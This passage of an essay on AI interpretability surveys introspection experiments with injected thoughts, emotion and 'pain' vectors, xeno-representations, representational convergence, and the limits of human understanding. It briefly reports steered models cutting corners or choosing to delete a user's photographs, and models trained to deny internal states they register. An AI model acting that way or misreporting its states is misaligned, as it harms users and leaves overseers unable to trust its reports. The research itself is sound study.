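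Here the human model partly succeeds, although it should fail if premise 5 is true. Anyone who knew that desperate people cut corners could have guessed what the vector would do, even though Claude has none of the circuits that make people desperate. Claude learned from human writing which situations go with desperation and what tends to follow. But the vectors track whichever emotion matters to the text Claude is currently reading or writing, so if Claude is writing a story, they follow the character's feelings. A desperate man who writes a cheerful story is still desperate while he writes it. Sofroniew and colleagues found no comparable state that persisted in Claude's activations, though they allow that Claude could keep track of one in other ways. They don't claim that Claude feels anything.

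### Asking a model about its own states

Researchers can also use interpretability to check a model's reports about itself. For example, a researcher can put the thought of bread into a model and then see whether the model reports it correctly.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) reports experiments of this kind from 2025. He counts a report as introspective only if it meets four conditions. It must be accurate, and it must depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report. A model that calls itself a language model because it was trained to do so meets the first condition but not the second. The model must also not have inferred its state from its own earlier output, and it must in some way represent the state as its own, rather than just saying a word the state prompts, such as "bread". Lindsey says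 his experiments provide only indirect evidence on this last condition.

He told Claude models that he might inject a "thought" into their activations, and asked whether they noticed one. After he injected a vector made from text in capital letters, Claude Opus 4.1 immediately said that there seemed to be an injected thought, and connected it with loudness or shouting. At the best layer and injection strength, Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time, and other models did worse.

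In another experiment, he made it look as if the model had replied "bread" to an unrelated request. When he asked about the reply, the model said it was an accident. But if he had also injected the "bread" vector before the reply, the model accepted it as intentional. People in the choice blindness studies mostly missed the switch, but the model seems to have compared the word with its earlier activations, a comparison that was easy to fool.

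Later studies suggest that noticing an injection and naming it are separate abilities. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) tested two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. Qwen reported an injection in up to 54% of trials, depending on the layer, but never named the right concept in more than 14%. Three quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple". It never reported an injection when there hadn't been one, although the researchers ran only 30 such trials. They compare the result to Nisbett and Wilson's view that people can tell something has happened in their minds and then invent an account of what it was.

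Even Qwen's noticing of injected thoughts is less impressive than it sounds. With an injection at one of the layers where it did best, Qwen also said yes 29% of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and 16% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It said yes more often when asked about the injection itself, so the injection must have done more than make it agreeable.

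*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found part of the mechanism in another open model, Gemma 3 27B. Some features make the model answer "no" by default. An injection activates other features in earlier layers, which suppress that default. Before post-training, the model answered "yes" about 40% of the time whether or not there was an injection. Post-training enabled it to tell the difference but also seems to have taught it to deny having thoughts. When the researchers removed a pattern associated with refusing requests, the detection rate rose from 11% to 64%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7%. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues report a similar result. Their model denied nearly every injection, although its middle layers registered them. Giving it a document arguing that AI introspection is possible raised its detection rate from 0.3% to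 39.9% and hardly affected false alarms.

A model's denial of an internal state is poor evidence that the state is absent. Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, steered three open models with a vector that other researchers had identified with pain. With this vector applied, the largest model, Qwen2.5-32B, chose to delete a user's photographs rather than turn on a desk lamp in at least 80% of trials, compared with 16% to 29% under a "sadness" vector. A probe could distinguish pain from sadness almost perfectly using the activations just before the model reported on itself. Yet the model never named pain in 2,880 steered trials.

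"Pain" may be the wrong name for this vector. When Ferrara had a model complete sentences about how it felt, the vector produced words like "ashamed" and "worthless" but never a word for physical pain. A better label might have helped a little, but Qwen2.5-32B, without extra training, also said every time that nothing had changed. All three models are small and fairly old, so newer ones might do better.

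Training can improve self-reports. In *Training Introspective Behavior*, Rivera (2025) raised a small model's accuracy at detecting injected thoughts from 0.4% to 85%. But a model may learn to give the right report without using the state it is reporting on. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found that ordinary training caused this, and that altering the internal state during training could prevent it.

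In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) tried to distinguish real self-reports from lucky ones. They trained a model to choose products for 100 fictional characters, each with hidden preferences. Gregor Samsa, for example, might care more about a washing machine's noise than its price. They never trained the model to describe these preferences, but asked it to do so at different stages of training. Early on, its choices matched the intended preferences well (a correlation of 0.82), but its descriptions correlated only weakly with its choices (0.25). Later, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83.

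The researchers then made 32 pairs of models that chose equally well but differed in how accurately they described their choices. For each model, they estimated which of the newly trained weights mattered for choosing and which mattered for describing. These two sets of weights overlapped much more in the more accurate models, with an average similarity of 0.34 compared with 0.08 in the less accurate ones. So it may be possible to tell whether a self-report comes from the process it describes without judging its content. But the setting was very narrow. Nobody knows whether the method would work on a report about, for example, a model's motives.

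### How much these methods explain

No one can say what percentage of a large model researchers understand. The closest available figure is from Lindsey and colleagues, who estimate that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say that even in those cases they captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved, and they chose to publish cases where the method had worked.

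Lindsey and colleagues trace a replacement built from more readable features rather than the model itself, and they correct its errors with terms that nobody can interpret. They also copy the original's attention patterns, which determine which earlier words the model draws on, without explaining them. In one case where the model was finding the opposite of a word, the method couldn't detect an important step because it ran through those patterns.

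A feature can also look meaningful but have little effect on the model's output. Researchers label a feature by the passages that activate it, but one that is active in every text about Texas might have almost no effect on what the model writes about Texas. Interventions are the best check, but they have problems too. To make the model produce a synonym instead of an opposite, Lindsey and colleagues had to activate the synonym features at six times their normal strength. This shows that the model can respond to those features, but they might matter less at normal strength. A pattern can also affect one kind of behaviour and not another. The "pain" vector changed which button the model pressed, but when Ferrara added it at the point where a model was about to report on itself, the model still didn't answer "pain".

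The features researchers find depend on the tool as well as on the model. If they train a sparse autoencoder on different text, or allow it more features, it will divide up the same activations differently. This makes it hard to interpret a failure to find a feature. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes plans a rhyme in advance. After a line ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" were active before the model began the next line. They found such features in only about half the poems they examined, and couldn't tell whether the model hadn't planned the other rhymes or their tool had missed the planning.

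In its basic form, the Jacobian lens can find only concepts that correspond to a single token. Neuroscientists at Stanford's Luo Lab write that, because every part of AI networks is visible, the goal is to explain how they work in concepts humans can understand. That will be difficult wherever a network relies on a concept that people have no word for.

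## AI concepts that have no human equivalent

Russian has separate everyday words for light blue and dark blue. English has no single everyday word for the lighter one, but English speakers can see the difference and say "light blue". People can easily describe a concept they already have, even without a word for it. An AI that used concepts people lacked altogether would be much harder to understand, because a researcher might know everything else about one of its internal states without knowing what it represented.

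*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) defines a xeno-representation as a stable internal representation that a model uses and for which humans have no adequate concept. The paper makes a reasonable case that such representations could exist, but reports no confirmed example. Some evidence supports the opposing view, that capable minds tend to arrive at the same concepts, but so far it mostly concerns broad categories.

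### Finding a representation and saying what it means

Pierucci and colleagues use M for all the distinctions that a particular model represents and uses. H is the part of M that people can adequately relate to concepts of their own, such as refusal or location. X is the remainder, which contains the xeno-representations:

X = M \ H.

A mathematically definable pattern belongs to M only if it also tracks some regularity reliably and the model uses it in its computation.

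The claim that an AI could have concepts with no human equivalent is stronger than what people usually mean when they call AI alien. A machine could have superhuman abilities or strange goals, or propose research that no scientist would have thought of, and people might still understand these once someone described them. New combinations of familiar ideas don't count as such concepts either, since anyone who knows what women and fish are can understand what a mermaid is without having met one.

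The proposal depends on separating finding a representation from saying what it means. Suppose researchers find a pattern in a model that becomes active for certain exceptions to legal rules, certain musical cadences, and certain computer programs in which a late step changes the result. They can measure the pattern, strengthen it, and record how the model's answers change. They might guess that it represents an overturned expectation, but then find that it is inactive for most overturned expectations and be unable to say what the cases that activate it have in common. They would have some predictive and mechanistic understanding of the pattern but very little interpretive understanding.

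Pierucci and colleagues list three properties that would mark a candidate:

1. Researchers can find the same structure repeatedly across a defined range of contexts.
2. Changing the structure affects the model's computation or behaviour.
3. The available methods of interpretation give weak or unstable accounts of its meaning, even though the structure itself is stable.

Researchers can already test for the first two with probes and steering. The third is harder to test because it is a failure to find something. If five people give a feature five different labels, there may be no human concept that fits it, but they may also have missed the right concept, or their tool may have blended two ordinary features into one. Someone could still think of a concept that fits, which would move the candidate from X to H, and no experiment can rule that out.

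The paper's examples, such as the "echoid" and the "xenofold", are hypothetical. Pierucci and colleagues also discuss Claude's behaviour in the year's security incidents, but they say it is not evidence of a xeno-representation. The echoid doesn't meet the definition. It would make words far apart in a text more likely to share a spelling feature, such as a particular letter. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that people could describe this peculiar tendency completely.

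Pierucci and colleagues compare the lack of examples of such concepts to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we have seen no sign of extraterrestrials when they could live in so many places. A network could organise information in an enormous number of ways, yet researchers keep finding familiar concepts. Pierucci and colleagues think this is largely because researchers look for familiar concepts. A probe needs examples that people have already labelled, and researchers often judge a sparse autoencoder by whether they can name its features. This criticism of the methods is fair, but language models may also contain mostly human concepts because they learn mostly from human writing. Pierucci and colleagues themselves expect a large overlap.

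The closest thing to a real example of an AI concept with no human equivalent comes from image recognition. In 2019, Andrew Ilyas, Aleksander Mądry and colleagues made tiny changes to photographs until a trained network put them in the wrong category. The network might now classify a picture as a cat when people still saw a dog. The researchers labelled each altered picture with the network's wrong answer and trained a new network on only these pictures. To a person, nearly every label was wrong. Yet the new network recognised cats in unaltered photographs far more often than chance. The changes must have added something that goes with cats in ordinary photographs but that people can't see.

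Neural networks can rely on real patterns that people don't notice. It is less clear that these patterns are new concepts, because we know the network used them to recognise cats. A xeno-representation would be harder to understand, because people also couldn't say what the pattern was a sign of.

### The cardinality argument

Pierucci and colleagues also argue mathematically that a model contains more possible distinctions than anyone could describe. Let Z be the set of all possible states of a network's activations at a given point in its processing. A property, such as "the refusal pattern is stronger than 0.5", picks out the states that have it, so every property corresponds to a subset of Z. The argument then has four steps.

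1. A description is a finite string of symbols from some alphabet. All such strings can be put in a single list, with the shortest first and strings of equal length in alphabetical order. Mathematicians call a set that can be listed like this *countable*.
2. Each string describes at most one property, so the properties that have descriptions are countable too. Call them P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on.
3. If the numbers in a state can vary continuously, Z is infinite, and the set of all its subsets is not countable. To see why, choose an endless series of different states, s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on. Let Q be the property that s₁ has if and only if it lacks P₁, that s₂ has if and only if it lacks P₂, and so on. Q differs from every property on the list in at least one state, so it isn't on the list.
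4. Some properties of the network's states therefore have no finite description.

The proof is correct, but as Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge, it concerns possible distinctions, not those a trained model uses. Nearly all subsets of Z are arbitrary collections of states that would not be useful for any model to track.

A real network stores its numbers with limited precision, so Z, the set of its possible states, is finite. If Z contains N states, there are 2ᴺ properties, and anyone could in principle describe each one by listing the states that have it. However, more than half of the properties need descriptions of at least N − 1 bits, because there are too few shorter strings. Even for a tiny network state of ten numbers, each stored in 16 bits, N is 2¹⁶⁰, or about 10⁴⁸, so most descriptions would be too long for anyone to write.

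But a network couldn't use a property that is too long to describe. If a model uses a distinction, its weights and code compute it, and these fit in a file. Someone can therefore describe the distinction as "the states for which this part of the network gives a result above 0.5". The description might run to billions of numbers and mean nothing to its reader, but it would be finite and correct. The counting argument therefore gives us no reason to expect xeno-representations, because the properties that are too long to describe are ones the model doesn't use. Whether a person could understand the descriptions of the distinctions a model does use depends on human abilities, which the argument doesn't address.

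### Why different minds might share concepts

In "Communication with Alien Intelligence" (1985), the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky argued that we could probably talk to extraterrestrials because they would have faced the same basic problems as us. Every intelligent creature has limited time, space and materials, so it needs ways to represent objects, causes and goals, and to remember what worked.

Minsky also thought that simple ideas have few close alternatives, so minds that search for useful ideas tend to find the same ones. He and his student Daniel Bobrow once ran the first few thousand of the simplest possible computer programs. Most of the programs stopped, erased their data or got stuck in loops. The few that did anything interesting all did the same kind of counting. Minsky concluded that aliens would probably discover arithmetic much as we know it.

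This argument works well for arithmetic but less well for complicated ideas, since there may be many good ways to think about a marriage or an economy. People and an AI may also solve the same problem in different ways. Claude 3.5 Haiku doesn't add 36 and 59 the way people learn to at school, though people could understand its method once researchers had traced it.

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed a more general reason for minds to agree, called the *natural abstraction hypothesis*. The hot pan in the kitchen contains something like 10²⁵ atoms. Someone who wants to know what will happen to a hand that touches it in a minute's time has no use for their exact positions, because the effects of nearly all those details get lost in the jostling of the atoms. The pan's temperature, material and shape are enough. If X is the exact state of the pan and Y is something further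 away in space or time, there is a short summary *f*(X) such that, approximately,

P(Y | X) = P(Y | *f*(X)).

Wentworth divides the hypothesis into three claims: that most physical systems have short summaries of this kind, that many kinds of mind learn to use roughly the same summaries, and that these are the concepts people use in everyday thought. If all three are true, an AI that learns about pans should form a concept close to our idea of temperature, whatever it is made of. But the third claim could be false even if the first two were true, and different AIs would then share concepts with one another but not with us.

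The best-known version of this idea for neural networks appears in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024). According to the hypothesis, as networks improve, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whether they learned from pictures or from text. The name refers to Plato's story of prisoners who see only shadows on the wall of a cave. In this analogy, a photograph and a sentence can be two shadows of the same event.

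Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect AI systems' representations to converge. The more tasks a system must perform, the fewer representations work well for all of them, so general-purpose systems have less room to differ. Larger networks are more likely to find the best solution, if there is one. Networks also tend to learn simple solutions, which should keep larger networks from settling on needlessly complicated ones.

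They also prove that two learners would agree in an idealised world. Each learner sees pairs of observations and learns which ones tend to occur close together in time. It represents two observations *a* and *b* as similar to the degree that they occur together more often than chance would predict:

*K*(*a*, *b*) = log [P(*a*, *b*) / (P(*a*)P(*b*))].

Suppose a stove appears in 1% of scenes and a pan in 2%. If they were independent, both would appear in 0.02% of scenes. If they actually appear together in 0.8%, that is 40 times as often, and *K* is the natural logarithm of 40, or about 3.7. If every event produces exactly one picture and one sentence, and no two events share a picture or a sentence, the probabilities are the same for pictures and sentences, so both learners end up with the same *K*.

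Real pictures and sentences do not always carry the same information. Huh and colleagues ask how words could convey what it is like to watch a total eclipse, or how a picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". They expect agreement only on the information that the two sources share.

### How much networks agree

Huh and colleagues measured agreement between vision and language models using 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. For each image, they found the ten other images that a vision model represented as most similar, and the ten other captions that a language model represented as most similar to that image's caption. They then counted how many items appeared in both sets. Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with vision models. But the highest score was only 0.16 out of 1, an average of 1.6 shared items out of ten, compared with about 0.1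 expected by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 indicates strong agreement.

Their measure is local, because it considers only each item's nearest neighbours. Global measures compare the similarities among all the items at once, and many of these had also suggested that larger models agree more. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found two reasons to distrust that result. Global scores tend to be higher when networks use longer lists of numbers, even if the networks have nothing in common. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so a deeper network has more chances to score well by luck.

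Gröger and colleagues corrected for both problems by shuffling the captions so they no longer matched the images, then calculating the best match again. They repeated this many times to find a threshold τ that scores from mismatched pairs rarely exceed. They then replaced each raw score *s* with (*s* − τ)/(1 − τ), or with zero if it was below the threshold. For example, a raw score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30 becomes 0.14.

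After this correction, the correlation between a language model's ability and its global agreement with vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on one common measure. When agreement was measured by shared neighbours instead, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks are converging on which things are close to one another, but not on the distances between them or their overall arrangement. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis and present it as a refinement of the Platonic one.

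Even the agreement about neighbours may be fairly crude. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Back into Plato's Cave* that with only 1,024 images to choose from, two models may pick the same neighbour because no other image is a closer match. If the collection contains only one other car, both will match a car with it. With millions of images, a vision model may choose a car photographed from the same angle, while a language model chooses a caption about the same make of car. When they increased the collection to 15 million, the agreement score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. They conclude that the models agree on broad categories but organise the details differently, and compare this to the overlapping *Umwelten*, or perceptual worlds, of different organisms.

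Researchers were still arguing about these results in the autumn of 2026. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) looked for similarities between models beyond immediate neighbours. They linked all the items into one network with the shortest possible total length, like the shortest set of roads joining every town in a country. Better models' networks had more links in common, but the lengths of the links did not become more similar. Such a network always links each item to its nearest neighbour, however. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) found that these links made up about 88% of those that vision and language models shared, so the new measure mostly repeats the comparison of nearest neighbours.

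Shi and colleagues also found a problem with the correction for chance. In one family of language models, it changed the correlation between model size and global agreement from 0.68 to −0.85, and they could predict that drop from features of the individual models. When they compared fixed layers instead of choosing the best match, the correction did not reverse the trend. They therefore think global convergence is still an open question. They attribute at least part of the fall that Koepke and colleagues found to the test becoming stricter as the collection grew, since the ten nearest of 15 million items are much closer than the ten nearest of a thousand.

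A capable AI will therefore probably have something like our concept of a car. We can infer less about finer distinctions, where the measured agreement is weakest and a xeno-representation would be easiest to miss.

### Why agreement between AIs is not enough

Even if the strongest form of the Platonic hypothesis were true, and all advanced AIs ended up with the same representations, people might still not understand them. Pierucci and colleagues point out that two models could converge on a distinction that has no human equivalent. Researchers who found it could be confident that it was not an accident of one model's training and still have no idea what it meant.

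Agreement between models doesn't show what their representations are about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) accepts that models may converge on a shared statistical model of what they observe, but objects to treating this as evidence of a single underlying reality. Two models trained on the same kind of data could learn the same misleading correlation. If every photograph of a cow in both training sets included grass, both models might represent cows and meadows as similar, and their agreement wouldn't be evidence of a real similarity.

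People also designed the systems that the existing evidence comes from, made their training data, and chose the pictures and captions used to test them. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that developers often try to imitate human reasoning, which could push models towards human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. They add that a system built for one narrow purpose might not converge with the others.

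Better models of reality could make an AI's concepts less like ours. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an undated essay, argues that this depends on the kind of concept. It suggests that an AI that had learned to recognise dogs as reliably as people do would probably keep using much the same features as we do, because there may be no better way to identify a dog. But physicists have replaced their concepts of matter and motion several times since the ancient Greeks, and an AI that surpassed today's physicists might replace them again. A modern physicist sent back to the year 500 with a box of electronics would have great difficulty explaining how it worked, and the AI might have similar difficulty explaining its new concepts to us.

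The essay also predicts that an AI will invent many concepts for particular jobs. Nobody would think of a pawn without the game of chess, because a pawn is defined by what the rules let it do. An AI working on tasks that people have never done could need thousands of such concepts. People might find each one easy to learn, but only after learning the task it was made for.

Working together could also lead AIs away from human concepts. Pierucci and colleagues cite experiments in which agents trained to cooperate invented codes that worked almost perfectly for them but were hard for people to interpret. In other experiments, agents that started with human language drifted away from it when the training rewarded only success at the task. A private code can still express ordinary ideas. But such training may also change what the agents represent, because it rewards any distinction that helps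 them cooperate, whether or not people would draw it.

### Teaching people an AI's concepts

If people lack one of an AI's concepts, they may be able to learn it. Most people can't see ultraviolet light, but they have formed a sound concept of it from instruments, sunburn and the theory of light. The best evidence that people can learn a concept from a machine comes from chess.

Google DeepMind's AlphaZero became better at chess than any human by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for knowledge in AlphaZero that chess players didn't already have. *PNAS* published a version in 2025.

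The researchers started from positions where AlphaZero had considered more than one plan. For each concept, they looked for a vector that scored the network's internal states higher along its preferred line of play than along a rejected one. Many vectors would do this, so they chose the one whose entries had the smallest total absolute value, which tends to leave most entries at zero and keep out irrelevant information.

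The researchers then used two tests to discard most kinds of unpromising candidate concepts. A concept had to be teachable, meaning another AI with no knowledge of it could learn it from examples and use it to choose moves. It also had to be new, meaning it contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones.

In the final stage, four leading grandmasters tried to solve positions that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new positions. In one example, most players would attack on the king's side by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to the first row to start regrouping its pieces on the other side of the board.

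All four grandmasters chose AlphaZero's moves more often after seeing its solutions, and their comments suggested that they understood its plans. The sample was very small, and some of the improvement may have come from practice at this kind of puzzle. The result still shows that an AI can contain useful knowledge that the best human experts hadn't put together, and that they can learn some of it from examples, without anyone naming or defining it.

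The chess study by Schut and colleagues doesn't show that people could learn every concept an AI has. The researchers selected the concepts that were easiest to teach, and their pupils were grandmasters, who know more about chess than almost anyone. Their method could also find only concepts that correspond to a single direction in the network's activations. Many of the concepts they found combined familiar chess ideas in ways that break the usual rules of thumb. Because the grandmasters already knew the parts, these concepts are closer to the idea of a mermaid, which combines a woman and a fish, than to a xeno-representation, which has no human equivalent.

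Examples alone may not be enough if people want to discuss a concept or ask an AI to use it. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes inventing words, both for human concepts that machines need to learn and for machine concepts that people need to learn. A good word would be general enough to use in many situations but specific enough to be precise. As a first test, the researchers made one word that controls the length of a model's answers and another that makes its answers more varied.

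*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) describes how to teach a model such a word. The researchers add the word to the vocabulary of a small model, Gemma 3 4B, and represent it with a list of numbers that initially has no particular meaning. They then show the model requests that use the word, paired with suitable answers, and adjust only those numbers until the model is likely to give such answers. Nothing else in the model changes, so the word has to work with concepts the model already has.

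Researchers gave a language model a new word that made it answer in a single sentence. When they asked the model for synonyms, its suggestions included "lack". Using "lack" in place of the new word also affected the model's answers, even though nobody who wanted a short answer would ask for a "lack answer". The researchers call this a "machine-only synonym", a word that works as a synonym for the model but not for people.

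The link between "lack" and short answers is a small, real example of a model connecting things that people wouldn't, but it doesn't reveal a missing human concept, because everyone understands what a short answer is. The words for length and variety also started from human ideas, so they show that people can teach a model a new word for something people already understand. Making a word for a machine's concept and teaching it to people would be a harder test. Researchers could take a pattern that nobody had managed to label, give it an invented name, and show people texts that do and don't activate it. If they could then sort new texts correctly, they would have begun to learn the concept, even if they couldn't define it.

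## Limits on what human minds can grasp

The grandmasters could learn AlphaZero's plans because those plans were within human understanding. Some philosophers think no human mind could grasp certain truths, because evolution shaped our brains for survival and reproduction. If some of those truths are about how an AGI thinks, teaching could not make people understand them. A large model may also contain more than anyone could study in a lifetime, which would limit people's understanding even if they could grasp every concept in it.

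### The case for cognitive closure

In 1989 the philosopher Colin McGinn defined a mind as *cognitively closed* to a property if its ways of forming concepts don't allow it to grasp that property. A dog, for example, is closed to the properties of electrons. Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, explain that the definition excludes limits set by our location, such as our inability to observe anything beyond the edge of the visible universe, which any creature here would share. It also excludes questions that people never answer for lack of time or money.

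Noam Chomsky draws a similar line between problems, which people could solve, and mysteries, which they never could. Heredity turned out to be a problem, which the discovery of DNA's structure helped explain. Chomsky thinks that an inborn capacity lets children learn human languages but not every possible language. He suggests that another inborn capacity lets people reach some scientific theories but not others, which alien scientists might find easy.

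Jerry Fodor's argument for the same conclusion has three premises:

1. Human minds have an inborn structure.
2. Any inborn structure limits the beliefs a mind can form.
3. If a mind can form only some beliefs, some important truths are beyond it.

*So some important truths are beyond human minds.*

Premise 1 is safe because, as Fodor points out, things without any such structure, like bricks, don't learn. Premise 2 is nearly as safe, but Premise 3 is doubtful. To reach a conclusion about AGI, we would also have to assume that some of the truths we can't grasp are about how an AGI works. Neither Fodor nor Chomsky identifies which truths these are, and it's hard to see how anyone could.

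McGinn thinks some problems, including consciousness and free will, are beyond human understanding. He argues that people understand things by finding simple elements and the laws by which they combine, as geometry does with lines and planes. No combination of neurons seems to add up to an experience, so he concludes that we can't understand how brains produce consciousness. If he is right, people may never learn whether an AGI has experiences. But his argument gives no reason to expect the same trouble with its computations, because a network's units combine by known rules, and he thinks people can understand things of that kind.

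### Tools, other people and universal explainers

Vlerick (2014) rejects premise 3 in *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure*. He imagines one creature that locates a point by its coordinates and another that locates it by dividing space into nested frames. Each might be unable to use the other's method, yet both can pick out the same point. So a mind with only some of the possible ways of representing the world may still be able to represent all of it.

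This reply is weaker when people are trying to understand another mind. Bats find flies by echolocation, and frogs find them by sight. That difference doesn't matter if I only want to know where a fly is, but it's part of what I need to learn if I want to understand the bat. Vlerick allows that aliens could represent the world in ways that people could never make sense of. But an alien's way of thinking is also part of the world, so people might describe it in their own terms, as engineers describe sonar.

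Vlerick's other reply is that people don't think with their brains alone. McGinn compares the mind's limits to the body's: people walk easily, swim with effort and can't fly. Vlerick answers that people do fly, in aeroplanes, and that writing, mathematics, scientific instruments and cooperation extend the mind as aeroplanes extend the body. Kant argued that people could conceive of space and time only as absolute, and Einstein replaced that idea using mathematics that others had developed.

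McGinn could say that no tool will supply a kind of concept we lack. Vlerick thinks tools have already changed how people reason as well as how much they can calculate, and that nobody can foresee what later tools will do. He accepts that some things may turn out to be beyond us, but denies that this follows from our minds having limits.

The physicist David Deutsch is more optimistic. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he calls people "universal explainers". According to Centauri Dreams' *SETI* (2012), he argues that humans crossed a threshold with the scientific method, and that we can now, in principle, explain everything if we make the effort. Part of his case comes from the theory of computation. In 1936, Alan Turing described a machine that could carry out any computation any other such machine could, given enough time and memory. A person with instructions, a pencil and enough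 paper can do the same. Deutsch infers that one mind can outdo another only in speed and memory, and people can get more of both from computers.

A person can carry out a computation without understanding it. For example, someone could do by hand every multiplication that a language model uses to write a poem and never find out that the output was a poem.

### Following the steps and grasping the whole

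Vlerick and Boudry say that McGinn confuses having a true theory with the theory making sense to us. Physicists can use quantum mechanics to predict accurately what particles will do, although it's very hard to make intuitive sense of a particle being in two places at once. Scientists might likewise find the true theory of consciousness and still be baffled by it. The feeling of understanding is also a poor guide to truth. Ptolemy's astronomy, in which the sun goes round the earth, made sense to people for centuries.

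Grasping something involves a feeling, but it is also an ability. A physicist who can't picture a particle in two places can still predict what will happen if she moves a detector. By contrast, a reader could check ten thousand lines of a proof one at a time, find no mistakes, and still not grasp the whole, because she has no idea whether the proof would hold if its assumptions changed slightly. People who want to understand an AI usually need to grasp the whole, because they want to know what it will do in situations that nobody has worked through step by step.

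Neither McGinn nor Deutsch has shown whether people could grasp everything an advanced AI can. McGinn's examples suggest that some answers might never feel right to us. Deutsch's argument from computation suggests that people could follow any process step by step, given enough time.

### A trillion numbers

Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A year has about 31.6 million seconds, so a person who read one parameter every second, without sleeping, would need

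10¹² ÷ (3.16 × 10⁷) ≈ 31,700 years.

A person who read one parameter of a trillion-parameter model every second, without stopping, would read a quarter of one per cent of them in 80 years. A million people could read them all in less than twelve days, but each would see only a millionth of the model, and none would know what the numbers do together. Following the model's steps would take far longer. If it uses every parameter for each token, it performs about a trillion multiplications per token, so a person doing one a second would need about 31,700 years to work out a single token.

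Anyone who understands such a model must therefore rely on a much shorter description. Some short descriptions lose nothing, as when "a million sevens" describes a string of a million digits. Mathematicians call the length of the shortest program that produces a string its *Kolmogorov complexity*, and for some strings that program is no shorter than the string itself. As with the properties of a network's states, there are too few shorter programs for every string to have one, and fewer than one in a thousand strings of a given length can be shortened by more than ten bits.

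Training fits a network's weights to patterns in the data, so the weights are not a random string, but nobody knows how short an exact description of a large model could be. No program can calculate the length of the shortest description, called Kolmogorov complexity, for every string. People might therefore fail to find a short description of a model without ever learning whether one exists.

An exact description can also be short but useless. The rules of chess, AlphaZero's learning program and the random numbers it started from would take up very little space, and anyone who ran the program again in the same way would get the same network. Yet this description wouldn't help a grandmaster understand why AlphaZero moved its queen back to the first row. To help a person, a description must be short and let her work out answers quickly.

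If a model has no description like that, people have to leave something out when they describe it. They might say that it gives safe advice about burns, and be right 99,999 times in 100,000. If a million people a day asked it about burns, it would still give ten of them unsafe advice, and nobody could predict which ten. Researchers could check any particular question by running the model on it, but they would have to check each question separately.

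### Yampolskiy's impossibility arguments

In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that people can't fully understand an advanced AI. He calls an AI *unexplainable* if some of its decisions have no explanation that is both completely accurate and comprehensible. He calls it *incomprehensible* if, for some of its decisions, no human could completely understand any completely accurate explanation. The two definitions are nearly equivalent. He gives several arguments that advanced AI has both properties, and some of these arguments use theorems.

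One argument for limits on human understanding starts from the theorem that some strings have no shorter description. Yampolskiy says that a useful explanation must be simpler than the whole model but keep everything relevant to the decision, so he treats explanation as lossless compression. The theorem is correct, but it doesn't show that any decision by a real AI can't be compressed.

An accurate explanation can also leave a lot out. Yampolskiy imagines a lender's network that uses a hundred facts about an applicant to make a decision and explains it by citing one or two. He calls this explanation inaccurate because the other facts contributed too. But suppose the applicant has no income, and the network would have refused her whatever the other 99 facts were. Then "she has no income" is a short explanation, and none of the facts it omits could have changed the result. Other refusals may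 have no explanation this simple, but the counting theorem doesn't show which ones or how many.

He also argues that people can never fully understand some possible minds, because those minds have more states than a human mind. It does follow that a person couldn't have a separate thought for each state of such a mind. But engineers understand hard disks, even though a large enough warehouse of them would also have more possible states than a brain.

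Another argument uses Kurt Gödel's 1931 proof that any consistent set of axioms that a computer could list, and that covers basic arithmetic, leaves some true statements unprovable. Yampolskiy matches decisions to mathematical statements and explanations to proofs, and concludes that some decisions have no explanation. He concedes that this matching may not preserve what the decisions are about. A more serious problem is that a computer makes each decision in a finite number of steps, and basic arithmetic is enough to prove that those steps lead to that result. The proof may be far too long to read, but that is the problem of size again and doesn't depend on Gödel's theorem.

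Yampolskiy's other arguments do not depend on theorems about understanding. He compares people to simple automata, which can't recognise some patterns that more powerful machines can, but he accepts that with infinite time people would be in the same class as the AI. He also predicts that nobody could understand a concept that required an IQ above 250, since nobody has ever scored so high. But an IQ score compares a person with other people and doesn't measure how hard a concept is. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) suggests rating an algorithm by the minimum intelligence needed to design or understand it, but somebody would still have to work out that minimum.

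Yampolskiy has not proved that humans cannot understand advanced AI. He may still be right that some accurate explanations will be too long or complicated for anyone to use, but we can only find out by studying actual systems.

### Predicting the winner but not the moves

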